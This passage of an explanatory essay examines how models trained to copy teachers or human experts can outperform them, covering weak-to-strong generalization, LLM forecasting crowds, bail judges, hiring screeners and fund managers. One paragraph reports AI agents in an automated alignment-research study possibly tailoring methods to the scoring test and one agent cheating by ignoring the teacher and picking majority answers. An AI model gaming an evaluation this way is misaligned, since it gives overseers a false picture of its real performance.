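Geometry can explain how a student model can beat the teacher it is trained to match. Suppose the student's possible answers form a flat floor, the truth is a point on that floor, and the teacher's answers are a point above it. Training moves the student to the point directly below the teacher. By Pythagoras's theorem, the teacher's squared error then equals the student's squared error plus the squared distance between student and teacher. If the teacher's mean squared error is 25 and the mean squared difference between the two is 16, the student's mean squared error is 9.

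*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this argument to another measure of error, proving that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. This would be useful because anyone can measure the disagreement without knowing the correct answers. But the geometric argument assumes that the student can represent the truth and can't represent all of the teacher's mistakes. Large networks can represent almost any mistake, so something else has to stop them from copying their teacher's mistakes.

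*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories by the advantage they give the student: it can represent more than the teacher, has a stronger penalty for complicated solutions, or stops training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper then considers a student with none of these advantages, which may still be unable to copy its teacher exactly because it sees only a limited number of labelled examples. The inexact copying helps if the truth follows a few broad patterns in the data while the teacher's errors are spread over many minor ones.

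The student's gain over its teacher can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the most favourable case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. In other cases the improvement is smaller or absent. Yao and colleagues' theory also sets a limit, because their bound on the student's error contains a term that grows with the teacher's bias and doesn't shrink with more training.

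*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two effects, in which the student corrects some of the teacher's labels and extends what it has learned to cases those labels didn't cover. Averaging can still play a part in this. If pretraining has taught the student to treat reviews with the same meaning as similar, it groups a mislabelled "not good at all" with other complaints, most of which the teacher labelled correctly, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong one.

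### Better methods, some found by AI

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to recover more of the performance gap between two small language models. The models had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

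Several of the agents' methods used the student model's existing knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One recovered 78% of the gap by estimating how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each case and combining this with the student's own prediction. Another recovered 75% by training on only half of the examples, chosen largely because their labels matched those of cases the student treated as similar.

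The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have tailored their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, which suggests that it was not tailored only to the test. The next best recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming worse. One of the top methods produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The researchers also disqualified some entries for cheating. One agent on the mathematics task, for example, ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right.

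### Teachers of unequal skill

Most of these experiments have one teacher or many equally good ones. Human demonstrators usually differ in skill, and nobody may know which ones are good. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates each demonstrator's skill while learning from all of them. The method assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions.

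The method trains a model to guess which demonstrator performed each action. Suppose two drivers supply equal amounts of data, and one drives well 15% of the time and the other only 5%. The better driver then supplies 75% of the good actions but only 47% of the bad ones, so an action more typical of the better driver is more likely to be good. The method alternates between scoring the actions and updating its estimates of the demonstrators' skill. The learner then practises in the environment, using the scores as rewards.

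In simulated control tasks, the method outperformed earlier ones both when the demonstrators' share of good behaviour ranged from 10% to 90% and when it ranged from only 5% to 15%. In the second case, copying the most common behaviour would mean copying bad behaviour. The method did about as well as methods that learned from only the good demonstrations.

The demonstrators must differ in skill, because otherwise knowing who performed an action doesn't help to judge its quality. Even when they do, the good behaviour can't be identified from the data alone, since the data would fit equally well if the good actions were labelled bad and the skilled drivers unskilled. This resembles the problem of opposite goals that Armstrong and Mindermann described. To resolve it, the method requires an expert's judgement of at least one action. The method also assumes that all demonstrators share one kind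 of bad behaviour, which is a harder problem in practice because real people have different weaknesses.

### Crowds of AI models

AI models can also serve as the experts. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models to estimate the probability of events, using questions from a prediction market. He trained two aggregators, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to combine their answers. He scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. On 94 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended, a plain average scored 0.313, the neural network 0.264 and the regression 0.241. Both aggregators beat every individual model.

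The regression gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and its weights had almost no relation to the models' individual accuracy. Douven concludes that the regression was exploiting differences between the models' errors rather than picking the best forecasters. But answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is better than every model and the neural network, and only slightly worse than the regression. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

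A crowd's average can also be less accurate than its best member. Suppose three forecasters make independent errors, with a mean squared error of 4 for one and 36 for each of the others. Their plain average has an error of (4 + 36 + 36)/9, or about 8.4, roughly twice the best forecaster's. Weighting each forecaster by reliability would reduce the error to about 3.3, but this requires knowing how reliable each one is.

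In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate the number of disks in a jar, rate conference papers and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup. In each task, groups that discussed the question and agreed on an answer were more accurate than the average of their members' initial answers. Groups of three copies of the same model, tested in two of the tasks, gained nothing from discussion.

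But the best model's answers without any discussion beat those of the mixed groups in all three tasks. Google's model was best at counting disks and forecasting football, while Anthropic's was best at rating papers. The researchers could tell which model to rely on only after comparing the models' answers with the correct ones.

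## Bail decisions: judges compared with a model of judges

When researchers train a model on simulated experts, they know the right answer to every question. In bail cases they don't always know it, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues had to solve this problem before they could tell whether a model of New York City's bail judges made better decisions than the judges. Their solution relied on some judges being much stricter than others.

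### The decision and the records

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant, set bail that the defendant must post to go free, or refuse release. In most states the judge has to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, but New York law told judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date. The decision is not supposed to depend on guilt or punishment. Wrongly releasing a defendant and wrongly jailing one both cause harm. People jailed in New York City stayed for about two months on average, and jail before trial can raise the chance of a conviction and make it harder to find work later.

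The researchers obtained records of about 1.46 million arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, about half of which led to a bail decision. They set aside 203,338 of these cases for a final check and used the rest to train and test their models. The records included each defendant's age, criminal history and most serious current charge, whether the defendant was released and, if so, whether they came to court. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

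The judges also saw how defendants dressed and behaved, and had details of every charge. They received a recommendation based on six questions, such as whether the defendant had a phone and an address in the city. This gave them some statistical help, although the recommendation was not very accurate.

From the recorded facts, the outcome-trained model learned which released defendants missed court, and the model of the judges learned whom judges released.

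### Outcomes that the decision hides

The outcome-trained model predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the 1% of defendants it ranked riskiest. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court, so the judges were evidently not picking out a safe minority whose risk the model had overestimated.

Releasing these risky defendants doesn't by itself prove that the judges made a mistake. A judge might know that a defendant is more likely than not to miss court and still think jail would be worse. To rule this out, the researchers needed to know whether judges were jailing safer people while releasing these risky ones, but they couldn't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court.

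One remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. But the judge may have had a good reason to treat the two groups differently. In the researchers' example, judges can see gang tattoos, which aren't recorded in the data. If judges jail every young defendant who has one, the young defendants they release will have none, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of releasing those with tattoos.

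The outcome of release is unknown only for people whom judges jailed. If a model would jail someone whom the judge released, the records show whether that person came to court, so the effect of jailing them is known. The researchers therefore designed a test in which the models could jail more people but not release anyone whom a judge had jailed.

### The contraction test

In New York, defendants go before whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse, month and day of the week saw similar defendants on average. The researchers used this to sort judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

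The researchers' test, which they call contraction, starts with everyone the most lenient judges released. A model ranks these people, and the researchers count them as jailed, from the top of the list down, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges. They remove the missed court dates of everyone counted as jailed, then compare the remaining missed dates with the stricter judges' actual results.

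The second-most-lenient fifth of judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient fifth. The table shows the results for the two models and for jailing the same number of people at random. The random figures are calculated as simple proportions, so jailing 6.6 of every 82.9 released defendants removes about 8% of missed court dates.

| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Cut in missed court dates from jailing 6.6 points more | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% cut |
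|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.0% | 8.2 points |
| Second-most-lenient fifth of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model of the judges | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Outcome-trained model | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The stricter judges did only slightly better than a lottery would have. They could have reached their lower release rate by jailing additional people only from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but just a third of the extra people they jailed came from that group. The rest came from all levels of risk.

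This also explains how the outcome-trained model could do so much better without being especially accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who didn't, it rates the first riskier about 71% of the time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites figures of 64% to 73% for six existing pretrial tools.

Kleinberg and colleagues write that the model of the judges achieves roughly half the gain of the outcome-trained model. That is right for jailing, which the model of the judges reduces by 1.9 points and the outcome-trained model by 3.8. For missed court dates at the same level of jailing, the share is closer to a third: the model of the judges reduces them by 3.5 points and the outcome-trained model by 10.2.

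The rest of the gap comes from errors that averaging cannot remove. The researchers found that judges give too little weight to some recorded facts, such as criminal history, and a model of the judges does the same. The model's predictions were nearly uniform for low-risk defendants, since judges release almost all of them. Its predictions varied widely for high-risk defendants, which indicates that judges regularly treated some kinds of high-risk defendant as safe.

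Contraction is a fair test only if the most lenient judges are no better than the others at reading defendants in person. Otherwise, the models' results would partly reflect the lenient judges' skill. To check, the researchers trained a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released, then used it to predict the behaviour of people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been better at identifying who would miss court, this model would have underestimated how often the stricter judges' defendants did so, but its predictions were about right.

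The models still had one advantage, because the most lenient judges had already jailed 17.1% of defendants, using whatever they noticed in the courtroom. If they noticed anything useful, they had removed the defendants who seemed most risky before either model ranked the rest. The contraction test therefore compares strict judges with a combination of lenient judges and a model, and is weaker evidence of how a model would perform alone.

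### Ranking every defendant

The researchers also simulated using a model alone to rank all defendants by risk, releasing the safest first. Judges had jailed some of these people, so the researchers had to assume that they would behave like similar defendants whom judges had released. At the judges' release rate, the outcome-trained model reduced missed court dates by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could reduce the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without any more missed court dates. The model of the judges again did better than the judges but worse than the outcome-trained model.

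The tattoo problem applies here too, so Kleinberg and colleagues calculated a worst case for the outcome-trained model. Even if everyone the most lenient judges would jail were certain to miss court, 58% of the reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the reduction in jailing would remain. This much remains because most of the gain comes from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and their behaviour is on record.

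The outcome-trained model beat each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so its advantage did not depend on a few bad judges. Even an ordinary logistic regression beat the judges, although the more flexible model's gains were 25% larger. A version trained on cases up to 2012 did at least as well on cases from early 2013.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with 151,461 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large American counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of these counties ask judges to consider new crimes as well as missed court dates, so the outcome here was either of the two. The outcome-trained model reduced the rate of these outcomes by 18.8% at the same release rate, and the model of the judges again did better than the judges themselves. The data don't identify the judges, so this replication could not use contraction and had to rely on assumptions about jailed defendants.

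### Models of single judges

The model of the judges was trained on many judges' decisions, so it might have outperformed them just by acting as a vote among them. To test this, the researchers trained a separate model on each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. In the contraction test, each of these models outperformed the actual decisions of stricter judges.

In bail decisions, a model can outperform judges even when it is trained on only one judge's decisions. Averaged over thousands of cases, those decisions contain a better ranking of defendants than the one judges apply from day to day. But the researchers used each model to rank the lenient judges' defendants and compared the results with those of stricter judges in general. They did not compare each judge with that judge's own model, so a few judges might still outperform models of themselves.

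### What leads the judges astray

Kleinberg and colleagues infer that judges' departures from the model mostly reflect noise, such as the judge's mood or a detail of the defendant's appearance that the judge gave too much weight. The data can't show which, because nobody recorded either. The judges may also have misread other information that the records left out, such as details of the lesser charges. Two of the researchers later used defendants' mug shots to look directly for the influence of appearance.

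Changes in a judge's strictness could produce the same pattern. If a judge is strict on Monday and lenient on Tuesday, some fairly safe people will go to jail on Monday while riskier ones go free on Tuesday, even if the judge ranks everyone perfectly by risk on both days. A full jail, for example, might force judges to release people they would rather hold. The researchers checked this by making the outcome-trained model match the judges' release rate in every three-month period, and its advantage barely changed. This doesn't rule out day-to-day swings, which would make judges inconsistent but wouldn't mean they misjudge defendants' risk.

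### Mercy that looks like noise

A judge may also depart from the model on purpose, to pursue an aim other than accurate prediction. This is less of a concern with a model of the judges, because it copies their aims as well as their predictions where those aims depend on recorded facts. If judges are more lenient with teenagers, the model will be too. But it can't copy leniency that depends on something unrecorded.

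A model of a judge can prevent more missed court dates than the judge does, even if the judge predicts every risk correctly and achieves exactly what they intended. Suppose a judge has 100 defendants and a jail with 50 places. Based on the defendants' records, 50 of them have a 40% chance of missing court and the other 50 have a 10% chance. Ten people in each group are looking after a small child, which the judge knows but the records don't show. This has no effect on whether they will come to court, but the judge refuses to jail any of them. The jail therefore holds 40 people from the riskier group and 10 from the safer one, which prevents 17 missed court dates on average. A model trained on this judge's decisions learns that 80% of the riskier group go to jail and only 20% of the safer group. It fills the jail with the whole riskier group, which prevents 20 missed court dates on average.

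New York law allowed judges to consider family circumstances only as a guide to whether a defendant would come to court. But a judge who gives them more weight out of kindness has not made a bad prediction, and a more accurate one would not change the decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested several other aims that judges might have had, mostly using the outcome-trained model:

- **Preventing crime.** Judges might care more about new crimes than missed court dates. Releasing people according to their risk of missing court also reduced new arrests by 11.1%, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%.
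- **Racial equality.** Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people whom judges jailed and 90.1% of those whom the model would jail. When the researchers stopped the model from jailing more people from either group than the judges did, it lost almost none of its advantage.
- **Setting affordable bail.** Judges might have meant to jail risky people but set bail too low. Yet the riskiest 1% of defendants whom judges released without any bail missed court 59.2% of the time.

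These results make it unlikely that judges were giving up accuracy in predicting missed court dates to prevent violence or reduce racial disparities. They don't show whether judges were being merciful towards parents or people with jobs, because the data include no information on family or employment.

To address such unmeasured aims, the researchers used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions of whether defendants would get into trouble. Across 1,920 cases, these judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing risk against other aims as they wished would have had no reason to change their decisions.

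But judges may follow advice for other reasons. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed official advice may find the release easier to defend. The Philadelphia judges could have changed their decisions for this reason even if they had not misjudged anyone's risk.

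*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) found that at least 20% of the city's 25 busiest judges made prediction mistakes. Its test allows for judges' private information and for some of their other aims, such as leniency towards the young. The test could also give a wrong result if unrecorded family circumstances make a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to jail them.

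Missing court is also a crude measure of what a judge is trying to prevent, because it treats a defendant who oversleeps the same as one who leaves the state. If a judge can tell the two apart in person and releases the ones who might oversleep, many of those releases will be recorded as errors. None of the checks on the New York data addresses this possibility. The evidence that judges are inconsistent is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of that inconsistency is a mistake.

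### Judges who override a risk score

Many American courts now give judges a risk score that they can ignore. Their overrides show directly what human discretion adds to a statistical prediction. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a recommendation to release or detain, along with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The judges also see information that the scores leave out, such as a full description of the charges and any warnings from court staff.

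*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. A judge might override recommendations only because they want to release more people than the score's designers did. To separate this from disagreement about who is risky, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they tested whether releasing the 80% with the lowest scores would have led to less misconduct.

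Selective labels are a problem again, because the judges jailed some of those low-scoring people. The researchers estimated how these people would have behaved if released by comparing judges, who are assigned cases more or less at random. For example, suppose that three judges release 80%, 88% and 96% of low-scoring defendants, and that 14%, 15% and 16% of the people they release miss court or are arrested again. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all low-scoring defendants gives 16.5%. Unlike contraction, this method doesn't assume that judges are equally good at reading defendants. It does assume how the trend continues, but the researchers got similar results with several ways of extending it.

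On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

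The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts available to both the judges and the score. The less accurate judges did worse than this model of themselves, as the New York study would suggest, but the more accurate judges did better. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the score about equally often, for similar defendants. They evidently differed in their use of private information, and only for the more accurate judges did its value outweigh the noise that came with it.

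The researchers grouped the judges by their results against the score, so some of the better judges may just have been lucky, and the same luck would also help them against the model. They adjusted for chance when they estimated the share of judges in each group. They also found differences in behaviour that luck doesn't easily explain.

The best evidence so far that irrelevant events sway judges comes from cases in which a defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. After hearing such a case, the less accurate judges released a smaller share of other defendants over the next few working periods. The drop was about 12 percentage points at its largest. The people they did release behaved no better than before. The more accurate judges showed no such reaction.

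Other errors were consistent. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings from court staff, a strong one. In a survey, they also put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The more accurate judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of setting bail, so some of their success may have come from helping defendants rather than predicting their behaviour.

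Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges they rated as less accurate just had different aims. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes, and within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge. As in New York, these checks don't account for mercy that judges showed for reasons not recorded in the data.

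### From simulated gains to real courts

Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations assume that judges always follow the model, which real judges do not do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They also say the evidence is mixed on whether algorithms predict better than judges. People in laboratory experiments usually see a short written summary instead of a real defendant, and studies of court records have to estimate what jailed people would have done if released.

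A court could get more of the simulated gain by restricting overrides, but applying the restriction to every judge would also stop those whose overrides help. Exempting them would be hard without tracking each judge's results. In Angelova and colleagues' data, the better judges were similar to the rest in demographics, politics and years of experience. The one clear difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

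## Hiring and investment decisions

Courts won't release defendants at random to see who returns, but an employer can interview people its recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill reports an experiment in which a large multinational company did this when hiring software engineers, and the results favoured the model over the recruiters. By contrast, a study of fund managers suggests that the decisions a model fails to predict may be better than those it predicts.

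### A coin flip for each résumé

At this company, professional screeners read the applications and chose whom to interview. Other employees held the interviews, and the company used their reports to decide on offers. The company trained a model on four years of past applications to predict from a résumé whether the applicant would get an offer.

The label was therefore a later human verdict, not the screeners' choice. But it still depended on that choice, because the company counted everyone who was never interviewed as a failure. This puts the model somewhere between a model of the screeners and one trained on interview results.

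Over about a year, the model scored roughly 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly chose half of these to get an interview automatically, while the other half went through the screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

The screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 candidates anyway. The automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected, and the rest withdrew. The candidates whom only the model selected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom the screeners would also have selected. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer.

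Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, enough to move a middle-ranked programmer to between the 58th and 66th percentile. Productivity was measured as lines of code added or deleted per day. This is a crude measure, but colleagues reviewed all code and the company did not reward programmers for volume.

Candidates approved by both the screeners and the model did worse than those approved by the model alone, which suggests that the screeners noticed nothing useful that the model missed. Their ratings also added almost nothing to what the model's score predicted. The screeners seemed to have little faith in their own judgment, since they agreed with 60% of the model's choices when they didn't know what the model had chosen and 85% when they did.

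The gains came from candidates with unconventional backgrounds, such as those without an elite degree, a referral or previous experience. A simple weighted sum of a few facts could reproduce 70% to 90% of the benefit, although Cowgill argues that finding the right weights may require building the larger model first. This suggests that the screeners' main problem was not just noise but bias in how they weighted a few facts.

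### How a screener's accidents train a model

Cowgill argues that the screeners were biased but also inconsistent, and that their inconsistency produced the data that corrected the bias. Suppose a screener repeatedly chooses between an applicant from a group the screener favours and one from a group the screener undervalues. If interviewed, the favoured applicant would pass 30% of the time and the undervalued one 60%. The screener usually picks the favoured applicant, but occasionally something irrelevant, such as the weather or a sports result, leads the screener to pick the other.

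The company records who gets an offer and counts everyone else as a failure. A model trained on these records learns what share of each group's applicants get offers, then always picks the group with the higher share. The table shows the results after 100 such choices.

| How often the screener picks the undervalued applicant | Offers to the 100 undervalued applicants | Offers to the 100 favoured applicants | Pass rate of the screener's picks | Pass rate of the model's picks |
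|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12 | 24 | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24 | 18 | 42% | 60% |

If a screener always rejects applicants from a group they undervalue, a model trained on those decisions will copy them exactly, because the data contain no evidence of how the rejected applicants would have performed. For example, the records would show 100 applications and no offers whether all of those applicants would have passed their interviews or none would have.

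If the screener is only slightly inconsistent, the model does worse than the screener. The undervalued applicants do well when they get interviews, but they get too few to receive more offers in total than the favoured group. The model therefore always picks the favoured applicant, while the screener sometimes picks an undervalued one by accident and does better as a result. If the screener is inconsistent enough, the undervalued group receives more offers in total, and the model always picks applicants from that group.

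If the pass rates are p₀ for the favoured group and p₁ for the undervalued one, the model switches when the screener picks the undervalued applicant more often than p₀/(p₀ + p₁), which is a third of the time in this example. The worse the screener's mistake, the less inconsistent the screener has to be for the model to switch. The threshold would be 10% if the pass rates were 10% and 90%, but about 47% if they were 45% and 50%.

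A model trained only on the screener's choices would pick the favoured applicant in all three rows of the table. Inconsistency corrects a bias only if the labels also contain information about what happened after the unusual choices, so Cowgill's result doesn't show that a pure model of the expert can overcome the expert's bias.

The interviewers' verdicts must also be reasonably fair. If they wrongly failed more than half of the good candidates from the undervalued group, the group's recorded pass rate would be below 30%. The model would then favour the wrong group even if the screener chose between the two groups at random. The accidents also can't be responses to unrecorded signs of talent.

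Decisions made by consistent experts can be poor training data. Models could help most where human decisions are inconsistent, but they also fit past records worst there, because inconsistent decisions are hard to predict. A company that chose where to use models by how well they fitted past decisions would tend to avoid the areas where they could help most.

Cowgill reports that the largest gains in the experiment came from candidates whom screeners had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. However, the section on the role of noise is blank in the 2020 draft, so there is much less evidence for this explanation than for the finding that the model's candidates did better.

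### Interviewing people in order to learn

A company could learn about unfamiliar candidates more efficiently by deliberately interviewing some of them than by waiting for screeners to let them through by accident. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration*, using records from a Fortune 500 company hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their applications alone, and only 10% of the people they interviewed took a job there.

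The researchers trained a standard model on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict who would get and accept an offer. Unlike the company in Cowgill's experiment, they left out applicants who weren't interviewed, because counting them as failures confuses the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality.

They also built a model that gives weight to exploration. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted 20% chance of getting the job. The first resembles hundreds of past candidates, so the plausible range is 17% to 23%. The second resembles hardly any, so the range is 5% to 35%. The model ranks applicants by the top of the range, so it picks the second. The result of the interview then goes into its training data, which makes its predictions about similar applicants less uncertain.

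The researchers had both models choose among nearly 40,000 applications from January 2018 to April 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Share who would get the job | Black or Hispanic share | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models chose much better candidates than the recruiters did, by the company's own measure. Compared with the recruiters' choices, the standard model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model favoured people with unusual records, and Black and Hispanic applicants were scarce in the data, so it selected more of them without being instructed to seek diversity. When the researchers ran this model without data on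 race, ethnicity and gender, the share fell to 14%, which was still higher than the recruiters' share.

These results come from a simulation, not an experiment. Many of the applicants the models chose had never had an interview, so the researchers estimated these applicants' chances from similar people who had. This would overstate the models' success if the recruiters had turned people down for good reasons missing from the data. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so the researchers could test for this. If recruiters could recognise good candidates, the stricter ones should have ended up with better interviewees, but they did not.

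There is also little evidence that the exploring model learned anything during these 16 months. It chose more Black and Hispanic applicants mainly because its predictions for them were uncertain, and this advantage would fade if they did badly in interviews. When the researchers simulated a steady improvement in Black applicants' chances, the exploring model detected it much sooner than the standard one.

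The standard model's effect on diversity seems to conflict with Cowgill's experiment, in which the model helped women and racial minorities. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues gave their main models each applicant's race, while models like the one Cowgill studied generally don't use demographic data. Another, based on Cowgill's theory, is that recruiters may be inconsistent enough about grades or college subjects for a model to correct their mistakes, but too consistent about race for it to do the same there.

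Li and colleagues also trained a model of the recruiters, using only their decisions about whom to interview. Given one applicant who got an interview and one who didn't, it ranked the interviewed one higher 77% of the time, so the recruiters were fairly predictable. But among the people they interviewed, its scores were almost unrelated to who got the job, and any relation was slightly negative. Where it disagreed with the standard model about which interviewees to prefer, 5% to 8% of its choices got the job, compared with 17% to 20% of the standard model's.

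Copying the experts more consistently would not have helped much here, because the predictable part of their decisions was a poor guide. The comparison covers only people who got interviews, so the recruiters' usual preferences might still have screened out the worst applicants. But stricter recruiters did no better, so the comparison probably doesn't miss much of the recruiters' skill.

### Trades that a model did not expect

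The bail and hiring studies mostly suggest that people do worse when they depart from a statistical prediction, but in investing, skill may lie in those departures. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained models on data from 1990 to 2023 to predict what the managers of 1,706 actively managed American mutual funds would do with each stock they held.

For each fund, a neural network was trained on 20 quarters of records and then predicted, over the next eight, whether the manager would buy more of a stock, sell some or leave the holding roughly unchanged. Its inputs included the fund's past trades, the company's finances, economic conditions and what similar funds were doing. Its labels were the manager's decisions, not the returns that followed, so it was a model of the manager. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting the manager's most common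 action.

The unpredictable decisions were associated with better returns in all three of the researchers' comparisons:

| What the researchers compared | Less predictable | More predictable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings in each fund, by whether the model was wrong or right (yearly return) | 7.98% | 7.07% | 0.91 points |
| Managers, bottom and top fifths by predictability (return relative to similar funds over four quarters) | +0.36% | −0.42% | 0.79 points |
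| Stocks, bottom and top fifths by how predictably funds traded them (yearly return) | – | – | 4.24 points |

Adjusting for standard measures of risk barely changed these gaps. Managers with more of their own money in the fund were also less predictable, as one would expect if unusual trades came from extra effort. Advisor Perspectives (2026) quotes Lauren Cohen saying the trades the model can't predict are "where genuine alpha lives". Alpha is the part of a return that risk doesn't explain.

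That goes further than the first and third comparisons can support, because they sort holdings by whether the prediction was right, not by whether the manager bought or sold. Suppose the model expects a manager to leave two holdings alone, but the manager buys more of one and sells most of the other. If both stocks then rise by 10%, the purchase was a good decision and the sale was a bad one, but both count as unpredictable holdings with high returns. The trades themselves would show skill only if the stocks that managers unexpectedly bought did better than the ones they unexpectedly sold.

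The comparison of managers avoids this problem, since it uses the performance of whole funds. But the gap is under one percentage point a year, and Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, suggests several things other than skill that could explain it. Managers sometimes have to trade because investors put money in or take it out, and such trades reveal little about their judgment. A manager who drifts from the fund's usual style also becomes harder to predict, and may earn higher returns because the new style happens to do well. The adjustments for risk make style drift a less likely explanation, but they don't separate the trades managers chose from the ones investors forced on them.

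There is also some evidence that the predictable part of good managers' decisions is valuable. In a 2024 paper, summarised by LeCompte in *Anticipating Top Mutual Fund Stock Picks*, Jean-Paul van Brakel trained models to predict which stocks the best-performing American funds would hold. Stocks rated as likely holdings did better than those rated as unlikely, after adjusting for risk but before trading costs. The two results can both be true, because van Brakel's models copied only successful funds and predicted what they held, not how their holdings would change.

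### When a departure is more than noise

The unpredictable part of a decision can be noise or private information, and these studies suggest that the balance between them depends on the job. Résumé screeners have little chance to know more than a model, because they see much the same information, never meet the applicants and work fast. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. A fund manager can spend weeks investigating a company before buying its shares, and may learn things that are in no dataset.

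Competition may also matter. If graduates of a certain course make good programmers, they will still do so after every employer has noticed. But if every fund manager knows that a certain kind of company is a bargain, their purchases will raise its share price until it no longer is one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that markets may anticipate predictable strategies in this way. If so, a model that keeps only what managers have in common would retain the judgments already reflected in prices and discard whatever gave some managers an edge.

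Even so, the fund study compares different holdings and different managers, so it doesn't show that managers beat models of themselves. A direct test would start with each fund's portfolio, replace the manager's trades with those the model predicted, and compare the returns after costs. Trades the model failed to predict, including sales, would then count against it only if they improved the fund's returns.

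## Diagnostic models trained on clinicians' consensus labels

A doctor reading a heart trace or an eye photograph usually works from the same information the model is given, whereas a fund manager may know things that are in no dataset. A model trained on doctors' readings should therefore outperform the doctors if their readings are noisy, and they often are. But many of the best-known diagnostic models learned from consensus labels, which combine several doctors' readings, so part of their lead over individual doctors may come from combining those readings.

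### Why medicine trains on opinion

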